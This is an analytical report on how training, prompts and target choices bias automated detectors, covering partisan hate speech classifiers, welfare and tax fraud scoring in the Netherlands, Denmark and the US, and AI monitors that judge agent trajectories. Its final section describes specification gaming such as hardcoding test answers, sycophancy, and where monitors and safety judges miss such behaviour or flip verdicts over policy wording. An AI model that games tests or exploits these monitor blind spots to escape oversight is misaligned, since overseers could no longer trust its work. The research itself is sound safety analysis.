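Training and prompting can push a detector in opposite directions. Right-leaning Reddit text made RoBERTa flag more texts for most target groups, but authoritarian-right personas made Llama-3.1-70B flag fewer. Using personas to predict the effect of partisan training would therefore have given the wrong answer. Partisan text changes the model's associations before it learns the task from labelled examples, which may override some of the change. A persona prompt is given to a model that can already classify hate speech, and specifies whose judgement to imitate. The models also differ greatly in age and size, so the contrast can't be attributed to the method alone.

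Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, compared training and prompting in one model, though they tested its opinions, not its ability to detect anything. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in a dry academic style with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The model's answers then shifted in the same direction on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. When they instead put five of the training answers in the original model's prompt, its answers to new economics questions shifted nearly as much as after fine-tuning. Its answers on other subjects usually shifted in the same direction, but less than after fine-tuning.

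The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples while the prompted one was given five. But it suggests that fine-tuning on a small set of examples can have larger effects than testing them in a prompt would show.

The examples do not have to look political either. Fifty answers of workplace advice, written in the style of a human resources consultant who emphasises systemic causes, moved GPT-4.1 to the left about 90% as far as the left-wing economics answers had. Economics answers meant to be balanced moved it somewhat to the right. Mixing the slanted economics answers with an equal number of general-purpose ones halved the leftward shift and cut the rightward shift by more than half. The shifts in Gemma 3, a smaller open model, were in the same directions but weaker. An organisation could therefore change a model's outlook without intending to,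 but Graham and colleagues did not test whether this would change what the model flags.

No 2026 study appears to have fine-tuned a hate speech detector on a named set of political values and compared it with the same model prompted with those values. The closest test is *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), which studied "hope speech", or supportive comments, on LGBTQ+ news. It trained separate classifiers on labels from Republicans, Democrats and Independents. Performance was similar with Democrat and Independent labels and lower on every measure with Republican ones. The paper suggests that the underlying models' biases are closer to those of Democrats and Independents. Republicans might also have labelled less consistently, which would make their labels harder for any model to predict.

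### Combining several outlooks

If no single outlook is neutral, a platform could combine several. Feng and colleagues combined their four partisan versions of RoBERTa and reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2% on hate speech, compared with 88.8% for the best single version. On misinformation, the combination reached 90.9%, compared with 88.6%.

The researchers credit the improvement to the range of perspectives, but they compared the ensemble only with single detectors. Combining separately trained detectors often helps even when they all have the same outlook, because some of their random mistakes cancel out. To show that political variety helps, the researchers would also have needed to test an ensemble of four detectors that shared one outlook.

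The small gain also suggests that the four versions mostly make the same mistakes. If three detectors were each right 88% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 96% of the time. The ensemble will also miss any hate speech that all four versions miss.

Combining outlooks might improve even-handedness more than accuracy. Suppose a platform sent each post to Llama-3.1-70B under a left-wing or a right-wing persona, chosen by coin toss. At the rates Civelli and colleagues measured, it would catch about 57% of attacks on Democrats and 62% of attacks on Republicans. This 5-point gap is smaller than the 9-point gap in the Democrats' favour under left-wing personas alone, or the 19-point gap in the Republicans' favour under right-wing ones. But whether a particular post was flagged would depend partly on the toss. Having both personas judge every post would avoid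 this, but the platform would need a rule for disagreements. Flagging a post if either persona flags it would catch more abuse but also raise more false alarms.

*Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) trains a system to combine several verdicts into one that suits a given demographic persona, but some personas still got less accurate results than others under every method tested.

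## Welfare and tax fraud scoring

Governments also score people, often with more serious consequences than a deleted post. A welfare agency can use a risk score to decide whose bank statements to demand and whose home to visit. Most of these systems, like hate speech filters, learn from labels that people supplied. But a person gets a fraud label only after an investigation, so whoever chose which people to investigate also shaped the training data.

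### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which looked for many kinds of rule-breaking, including failure to report a change in income or living situation. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

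Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, through the city's mistake, its training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as a trained classifier made of 500 decision trees. Each tree assigns a person a value based on the answers to up to nine questions, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The questions draw on 315 variables, including age, neighbourhood, financial problems and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

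Braun and colleagues compared the model's scores for different groups of real people in the training data, such as parents and non-parents. They also copied the dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone and scored it again to isolate its effect. They counted a score as high-risk if it fell within the top 10% for the training data.

About 20 of the variables concern language. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone in the data had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. These variables are proxies for ethnic background, meaning they carry information about it without recording it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official adviser to the government, has concluded that treating people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. The proxy is imperfect, since Turkish speakers made up a smaller share of the high-risk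 group than of the data as a whole, and Rotterdam pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy.

The two tests can give very different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but making everyone in the data a parent of one child, with nothing else changed, raised the share of high-risk scores to only 1.09 times the average. Most of the excess therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. Combinations of characteristics had larger effects. Changing everyone in the data to a migrant mother made over 26% of the scores high-risk, more than five times the share when everyone was changed to a single Dutch man.

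The city withheld the fraud labels, so Braun and colleagues could compare only flag rates, not false positive rates. The model was not very accurate for anyone. According to internal documents, it was 50% more accurate than random selection, and in random checks about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the first figure means that flags were right one and a half times as often as random picks, about 32% of flagged recipients had broken a rule.

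### Learning only from people under investigation

Rotterdam trained the model on people it had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks. This is the selective labels problem: the city knows the truth only about people whom somebody chose to examine. For any group,

P(fraud given investigated) = P(fraud) × P(investigated given fraud) / P(investigated)

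A group's fraud rate in the training data matches its real rate only if investigators are no more likely to pick fraudsters than other members of the group. Rotterdam found some of its cases through random checks, some through anonymous tips and some through "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues warn that this mixture alone could bias the model. Suppose 20% of both men and women have committed fraud. The city checks men at random and finds fraud in 20% of cases, but it investigates women only after tips, which are right 40% of the time. A model trained on these cases would rate women as twice as risky as men, even if every investigator was fair.

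Recipients under 27 were also underrepresented, making up about 7% of the welfare population but only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people. Age was nonetheless by far the most important variable in the model, and younger people got higher scores. Even a simple fraud rate estimated from 52 people has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and the model was trained to find much finer patterns. The outlier detectors described earlier can give a small group high scores just for being unlike the majority, whereas a classifier with too few examples could score the group too high or too low.

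Retraining can turn selective labels into a feedback loop. Imagine two neighbourhoods of equal size, East and West, where 20% of recipients in each have broken a rule. The city opens 120 files in East and 80 in West, and finds 24 and 16 breaches. What happens next depends on how it uses those numbers:

- If the city divides next year's 200 investigations in proportion to the breaches found, it again opens 120 files in East and 80 in West. The imbalance never corrects itself.
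- If it sends every investigator to the neighbourhood with more breaches, it finds 40 in East and none in West. The record now makes East look like the only place with fraud.
- If it compares the share of investigations that found a breach, it gets 20% in both places and can see that they are the same. This works only if it chose the files in the same way in each neighbourhood.

Such a loop could have formed in Rotterdam, because the city retrained the model every year on data that included the results of investigations the model had prompted. Nobody has published evidence on whether this raised any particular group's scores over time. The random checks could have provided a fair test, but Braun and colleagues did not know which people in the data had been picked at random.

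Of the possible causes, the language proxies and the shortage of young people are well documented. The way the city chose past investigations probably introduced bias too, but no one has measured which groups that bias affected.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. An article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that outside auditors had found some of the data risked biased results and that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it had never run the test. It later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city told the journalists that it was designing a replacement but gave no details, and it appears not to have announced one by late 2026.

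### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. The city consulted experts and people who would be affected, and tested the model for bias. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, using group results that the city calculated at the journalists' request.

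Smart Check used only 15 variables, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. "Harmless" therefore means that staff saw no reason to investigate further, not that they had proved the application correct.

The table gives results for the first version. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

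| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate, according to staff | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Miss rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |

The model was much more likely to flag a harmless non-Dutch applicant than a harmless Dutch one, but its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants. Someone could therefore use the table to accuse the model of bias against either group. If the staff's labels were biased against non-Dutch applicants, the figures would understate how many of them the model wrongly flagged.

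Amsterdam chose to equalise the third row across groups, to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. This measure equals (1 − p) × f, where p is the base rate and f the false positive rate. A group with a higher base rate has a smaller share of harmless members, so those members can still be more likely to be flagged when the measure is equal across groups. At the base rates in the table, if the non-Dutch figure fell to 13.7%, harmless non-Dutch applicants would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for harmless Dutch applicants.

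To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. A made-up example shows the idea. Suppose the data contain 600 Western applicants, 50% of them investigation-worthy, and 400 non-Western applicants, 70% of them investigation-worthy. The overall rate is 58%. The following weights give both groups that rate:

| Applicants | Weight if investigation-worthy | Weight if not |
|---|---|---|
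| Western | 58/50 = 1.16 | 42/50 = 0.84 |
| Non-Western | 58/70 = 0.83 | 42/30 = 1.40 |

The model is then less likely to use a variable just because it happens to separate the two groups. In tests on past applications, this almost equalised the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. One share had been nearly twice the other. But it widened the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants. The city had not tried to correct for parenthood.

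From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all new applications, with real consequences for the people it flagged. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city also investigated more people, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

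Lighthouse Reports attributes some of the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but staff using the old process had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags but would not necessarily have removed the new bias. That bias may have arisen because the correction was too strong for the people who applied that summer, or partly by chance in a three-month trial, but the available figures aren't enough to tell.

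Smart Check's first model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, whereas staff in the old process seem to have been less likely to wrongly investigate them. This difference suggests that some of the model's disparity arose in the modelling, or from training on a population very different from the one it would screen, rather than from copying staff decisions. The city's labels could still have been biased in other ways, and variables that correlated with nationality could have acted as proxies.

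In November 2023, Amsterdam announced that it would shelve its Smart Check project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes the system as scrapped. According to another article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the pilot's manager had believed that Smart Check could make the benefits system more efficient and less biased.

### Unusual households and foreign ties in Denmark

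The Dutch models were trained on cases labelled as fraud or not fraud. Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, also looks for people whose lives are statistically unusual. In 2019 it had up to 60 models for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines four of them, using interviews and partly redacted documents.

One model, "Really Single", checks people who receive extra child benefit or pension because they live without a partner. It uses an isolation forest, an outlier detector described earlier. Its inputs include income, length of stay in an area, and the home's size and number of rooms. Measures of housing and "atypical" residence strongly influence the scores. Someone living alone in a big house or sharing a small flat with many others could stand out.

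Danish law does not define an unusual household. Officials gave Amnesty the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. That might well indicate a false address, but many less extreme arrangements are also uncommon in Denmark. A 2022 study that Amnesty cites found that 3% of older people in the Danish majority lived in extended families with children and grandchildren. The share was 14% among older Arab residents, 22% among those from Turkey and 41% among those from Pakistan. A detector that learns what is normal from all households could flag people from these minorities more often, even without data on ethnicity.

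This is a good reason for concern, but it does not show that flag rates differ between groups. The model checks only people who claim benefits as single and combines several inputs, and nobody has published its flag rates by ethnicity. Amnesty also interviewed a pensioner whose municipality had sent a letter questioning his marriage of almost 46 years because his wife had moved to a nursing home. His case shows how a narrow idea of family life can hurt someone, but Amnesty does not establish that a model prompted the letter.

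The agency said that 54% of the "Really Single" cases its control unit opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. This is a share of the cases investigated, not of all legitimate claims, so it isn't the false positive rate. The other 46% is well above what random checks would probably find if wrongful claims are uncommon. Neither figure is broken down by group, so they can't show whether immigrants or disabled people faced more unjustified investigations than others.

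Another model, "Model Abroad", is meant to find people who have moved away without telling the agency. It estimates how strongly each person is tied to other countries from inputs such as citizenship, travel, property and bank accounts. The agency compared these estimates with its previous cases and decided to focus on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. It then picked out those with the most suspicious living conditions. The model scores ties relative to other recipients, so a person's score depends partly on how strongly the others are tied to Denmark.

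Amnesty argues that this amounts to direct discrimination because citizenship is an input and the search focuses on particular foreign countries. It also says the agency could use simpler evidence, such as tax residence. The agency replied that citizenship has a low weight and can never produce more than a weak tie on its own. A person can be selected only if they have little or no attachment to Denmark and medium or strong attachment elsewhere.

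The reply is partly convincing, because having property and family abroad is more relevant to emigration than speaking poor Dutch is to fraud. The two conditions together should also exclude most immigrants who are settled in Denmark. But the agency's past cases are a weak basis for focusing on countries outside the European Economic Area, because they may have the same selective labels problem as Rotterdam's.

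A third model, which looks for parents who claim maternity pay from fictitious jobs, has a more obvious weakness. It learned what such fraud looks like from only about 30 known cases, all from 2016. Salary is one of its inputs, so if investigators had mostly looked at low-paid women that year, the model could have learned to associate fraud with low pay.

The likely causes in Denmark therefore differ by model. "Really Single" compares minorities with a mostly Danish reference population, "Model Abroad" uses citizenship and related proxies, and the maternity model relies on very few past investigations. No one has measured how any of these affects wrongful flags. Udbetaling Danmark refused Amnesty's request for data to test for bias, saying it held no demographic data of the kind requested and overwrites its lists of high-risk cases, so outsiders can't audit the old flags and the agency itself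 would struggle to.

Udbetaling Danmark denies that discrimination is built into its models and stresses that a caseworker must review every case before anyone loses money. That review matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that the special restrictions on automated decisions apply only if there is a decision, a machine alone makes it, and it significantly affects the person. Human review may prevent a wrongful loss of benefits, but people whom a model wrongly flags still have to go through the investigation.

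There is no public sign that the agency has withdrawn these models. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) continues the campaign against risk profiling, which its subtitle calls "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality". The Danish government is moving towards wider use of the technology. In October 2026, it had a bill under discussion that would allow AI in public casework, according to Computerworld's *Professor* (2026).

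### US tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a large set of audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the European agencies mostly lack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 72,000 of these audits to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They also had data on 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits.

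The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They assumed that these three clues are independent among people of the same race, which allows Bayes' rule to combine them:

odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio measures how much more common the clue is among Black people than among others. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, giving odds of 12 to 88. If someone's first name is twice as common among Black people, their surname three times and their neighbourhood four times, the odds become 288 to 88, a probability of about 77%.

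Because the independence assumption is probably false and each person's race is known only as a probability, Elzayn and colleagues calculated the disparity in two ways. The first method splits each person between the groups, so the taxpayer above counts as 77% Black and 23% non-Black. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods face more audits for other reasons, such as low income. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race, and confirmed that the first method understated the gap and the second overstated it. The true gap should lie between the two estimates.

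By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits these claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, it audited Black taxpayers about three to four times as often as others.

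The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. To find the cause of the racial gap, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the audit rate at the actual 1.45%. Some simulations ranked claimants by what the random audits had found, as if the IRS knew the results in advance. Others ranked them by a model's predictions. The table uses the lower estimates of the gap.

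| How to choose whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpaid tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $8,191 in credits; $9,595 in all |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,144 in credits; $5,952 in all |
| Largest total underpayment, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 in all |
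| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 in all |

If the IRS looked for the largest wrongly claimed credits, it would audit Black claimants more often than other claimants, but if it looked for the largest total underpayments, it would audit them less often. Official documents describe the main programme for selecting credit claimants for audit as a search for people who don't qualify, and actual audit rates closely resemble those that would result from predicting wrongly claimed credits.

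The two targets, wrongly claimed credits and total underpayment, pick out different mistakes. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules. The random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes, because someone who supports an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. The largest total underpayments usually come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black.

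Black claimants do make more of the errors that the IRS has chosen to pursue, so the extra audits they face are not simply false alarms. The objection is to the policy of pursuing those errors when larger sums are missing elsewhere. An audit can be a heavy burden for a low-income household because the IRS often withholds the refund until the audit ends.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap between the audit rates of Black and non-Black taxpayers. If the IRS chose audits knowing exactly which credits were wrongly claimed, the gap would be about 1.1 percentage points. Choosing them with predictions raises it to about 1.8, and the actual gap is about 2.0. One reason may be that the IRS checks claims for children against birth records, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are much more likely to lack the father's details. The IRS's real selection method is confidential,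 so the simulations can't show exactly how much the missing details contribute.

The simulated models learned from random audits, so their disparity cannot come from an unrepresentative reference population or biased past investigations. A government could collect perfectly representative data and still concentrate its investigations on one group because of what it chose to predict.

If the IRS targeted total underpayments, auditing the same number of credit claimants would cost roughly ten times as much, though the extra tax found would exceed the extra cost. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, because it takes more time and expertise. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants. Congress writes the credit rules and sets the agency's budget, but it does not require the IRS to prioritize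 wrongly claimed credits over other underpayments.

Elzayn and colleagues published the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. They found similar disparities in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 but have no figures for later returns, so the size of the gap in 2025 and 2026 is unknown.

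## How training and written policy change an AI monitor's verdicts

Some detectors watch AI systems instead of people. An AI monitor is a language model that reads an AI agent's output or its trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent did, and decides whether to flag it. Like the policy readers in the first section, it gets its norms from its training and prompt. Researchers can change either one and rerun the monitor on the same trajectories, so they can trace a changed verdict to its cause more easily than with the welfare models.

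### Misses and false positives in 22 monitors

To test monitors on labelled cases, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, assembled 3,010 samples in pairs, with one response to each task that misbehaves and one that doesn't. A monitor that reacts only to the topic of a task will flag both responses or neither. The samples cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), such as harmful advice or code with security holes.
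- Sycophancy and bias (962 samples), where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. The researchers kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming (876 samples), where a model appears to succeed at a task while defeating its purpose, for example by hardcoding the answers that a program's tests expect.

The gaming tasks contain a planted temptation, such as a promised bonus. This makes the labels easier to verify, but gaming that arises naturally may look different.

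Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open models as monitors, most costing less than $10 per million output tokens. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to flag more harmless responses, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Squaring the correlation shows that this trade-off accounts for about 29% of the variation in miss rates. Monitors also differed in skill, as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both measures and many other models did worse on both.

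Changing the prompt mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Asking GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence for its flags cut its miss rate from 36% to 25% but raised its false positive rate from 32% to 50%. Qwen3-14B was an exception. Its miss rate fell from 30% to 20%, and its false positive rate fell from 39% to 36%.

### Training on some kinds of misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on different parts of a collection of 153,581 labelled responses. The collection covered safety violations and sycophancy but not specification gaming, so they could check whether a monitor trained on misbehaviour that is easy to collect would recognise a subtler kind.

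Training a monitor on safety and permission violations in code cut its miss rate on those violations from 59% to 0%, with a false positive rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. It seems to have learned that code is acceptable unless it has a security flaw, and a program can hardcode its test answers without having one.

Training on sycophancy in question answering had nearly the opposite effect. The monitor missed few cases of almost any kind of misbehaviour, but its false positive rates ranged from 64% to 93%. It had learned a norm so strict that most ordinary responses violated it. Because it flagged most responses whether or not they were misbehaviour, its low miss rate is little evidence that it could tell the two apart.

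Training on the whole collection reduced false positives overall and improved detection of safety violations. But the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. It had probably learned to treat misbehaviour as normal when its examples didn't cover it.

These miss rates leave open whether training made the monitor worse at recognising gaming or just less willing to flag it. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B and published both error rates. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate the two explanations:

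d′ = z(share of harmful cases flagged) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If harmful and harmless cases have normally distributed scores with the same spread, as in the first section's worked example, d′ is the distance between the two averages. AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. The table's last column uses that formula.

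| Training of Qwen3-8B | Gaming code missed | Harmless code flagged | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 |
| Safety violations in code | 89.9% | 1.0% | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 15.2% | 79.0% | 0.56 |
| Everything | 77.9% | 0.7% | 0.88 |

Before training, the monitor flagged 57% of the gaming code and 47% of the harmless code, little better than chance. After training on everything, it flagged 22% of the gaming code and under 1% of the harmless code. It had become much better at telling the two apart, but its threshold for flagging had risen so far that it missed most of the gaming code.

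Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalises poorly to gaming, and this holds for the yes-or-no verdicts an operator would receive. A lower threshold might catch many of the missed cases, but they did not test this. The AUROC values are also rough, because a false positive rate of 0.7% on this benchmark represents at most three samples.

Instructions can move a threshold too. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). They studied chatbots' refusals rather than monitors' flags, but the same calculation applies to both. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusal than when told to prioritise answering. The effect on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe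 requests from safe ones, was smaller and less consistent. At a d′ of 2.4, the average shift in threshold would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

### Rewording the policy

A monitor that reads a policy should change its verdicts when the policy's meaning changes and keep them when only the wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether four inexpensive AI judges do this, using 500 agent trajectories from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Each judge read a trajectory with a six-point safety policy and classified the trajectory as safe or unsafe.

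A language model rewrote the policy in several ways, three of which were meant to keep its meaning: restructuring sentences, swapping in synonyms and moving exceptions to the front. One rewrite turned a rule against sharing private information without verified authorisation into a statement that sharing with authorisation is acceptable, followed by a statement that sharing without it is a violation.

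Three human annotators checked that each rewrite preserved six things: the force of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who must justify an action, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious an act must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed it preserved all six. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they did too.

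This check is careful but not conclusive. The researchers also made rewrites meant to change the meaning slightly, for example by softening "must not" to "should avoid", and the annotators rated 30% of these as fully preserving the meaning. Either those rewrites did not change the meaning or the annotators missed the change, in which case they may also have missed changes in the rewrites they certified. One published synonym swap replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", which a lawyer might not accept as equivalent.

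Judges can also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this noise:

excess flip rate = P(verdict changes after a rewrite) − P(verdict changes on a rerun)

The four middle columns of the table show excess flip rates. A negative rate means that rewriting the policy changed fewer verdicts than running the same prompt again. The last column shows the share of verdicts that changed between a strict and a lenient policy, with no correction for noise.

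| Judge | Noise on reruns | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | "Must not" softened | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
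| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues report that the largest effect of a rewrite that keeps the meaning was 9.1%, for DeepSeek when exceptions were moved. Gemini's result for restructured sentences was higher, at 10.4%, though Gemini also returned many unreadable replies, which these figures exclude.

In one of the cases behind these numbers, an agent republished copyrighted public health content. Human labellers had classified this as safe. DeepSeek did too in all three runs with the original policy, and also when the policy's sentences were restructured. When words in the policy were replaced with synonyms or its exceptions were moved, DeepSeek classified the same trajectory as unsafe, giving as its reason that the agent had not verified its permission to use the content.

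Adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes to the policy flipped 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts, before any correction for noise. Of these 43 flips, 35 were from safe to unsafe.

### When a changed verdict is a mistake

The strict and lenient policies cover the same six risks. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. If an agent gives a customer's address to a courier without asking, and no harm results, a good judge would call this unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one. Both verdicts are correct under the policy the judge was given, even if someone objects to that policy.

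Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32 to 71% of the four inexpensive judges' verdicts. All but one of the 398 flips went from unsafe to safe, the correct direction, so these judges do respond to the policy's content. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a judge that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one would pass it perfectly.

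ASSEBench provides a harder test, because people had labelled its trajectories under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differed for only about 10% of the safety trajectories, which Weng and colleagues call ambiguous. They call the rest clear. Switching between the two policies flipped 30 to 68% of the judges' verdicts on clear cases. The human standards were worded differently from the policies, so not every flip is an error, but strictness changed the judges' verdicts far more than it changed the people's labels.

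Flips are easier to call errors when the two policies mean the same thing. Weng and colleagues report that 18 to 43% of all flips under the five kinds of rewrite were between such policies and on clear cases. This figure includes noise and depends on the mix of cases. Half to three-quarters of the cases in this analysis were clear, depending on the judge, and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so flips scattered at random would fall in this category 30 to 45% of the time.

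The excess flip rate on clear cases is better evidence of a wording effect. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all statistically significant. So wording alone causes errors in these judges.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, to see whether scale solves the problem. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning flipped its verdicts no more often than reruns did, while the switch to the lenient policy flipped 59%, always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues nonetheless rate it "fragile", because 31% of its flips fell on clear cases after rewrites that kept the meaning. Since those rewrites caused no more flips overall than reruns did, this share mostly reflects the model's ordinary inconsistency. That inconsistency still matters to operators, because the model's verdict changed on about one rerun in sixteen,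 but drafting the policy more carefully would not fix it.

Weng and colleagues also claim that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to meaningful ones. This fits small changes better than large ones. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" weakens a rule, but it changed verdicts no more than moving the exceptions did. Switching between the strict and lenient policies, however, flipped far more verdicts than any rewording. That may be mainly because the lenient policy includes an explicit instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

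A judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. Under a second policy, built from ASSEBench's own risk categories, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate across the three meaning-preserving rewrites rose from 1.1%, the lowest of the four inexpensive judges, to 6.1%, the highest. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. An operator would need to test a monitor with the policy the monitor will use.

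### Judges from different developers

Models from different developers can also apply the same policy differently. In tests by Weng and colleagues, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63 to 88% of cases under the original policy.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined such disagreements more closely in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as doing as the user asks and giving sound business advice. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each received the full Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, and judged whether the answers complied with it.

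Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers, compared with about 51% if both had flagged at random at those rates. The other two pairs agreed on 72.4% and 76.8%.

Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of answers, and a difference in strictness can't explain all of it. If o3 were simply more lenient, Claude would have flagged everything o3 flagged, and the two would have disagreed on only 12.6% of answers. The flag rates imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of the answers and o3 alone about 10%.

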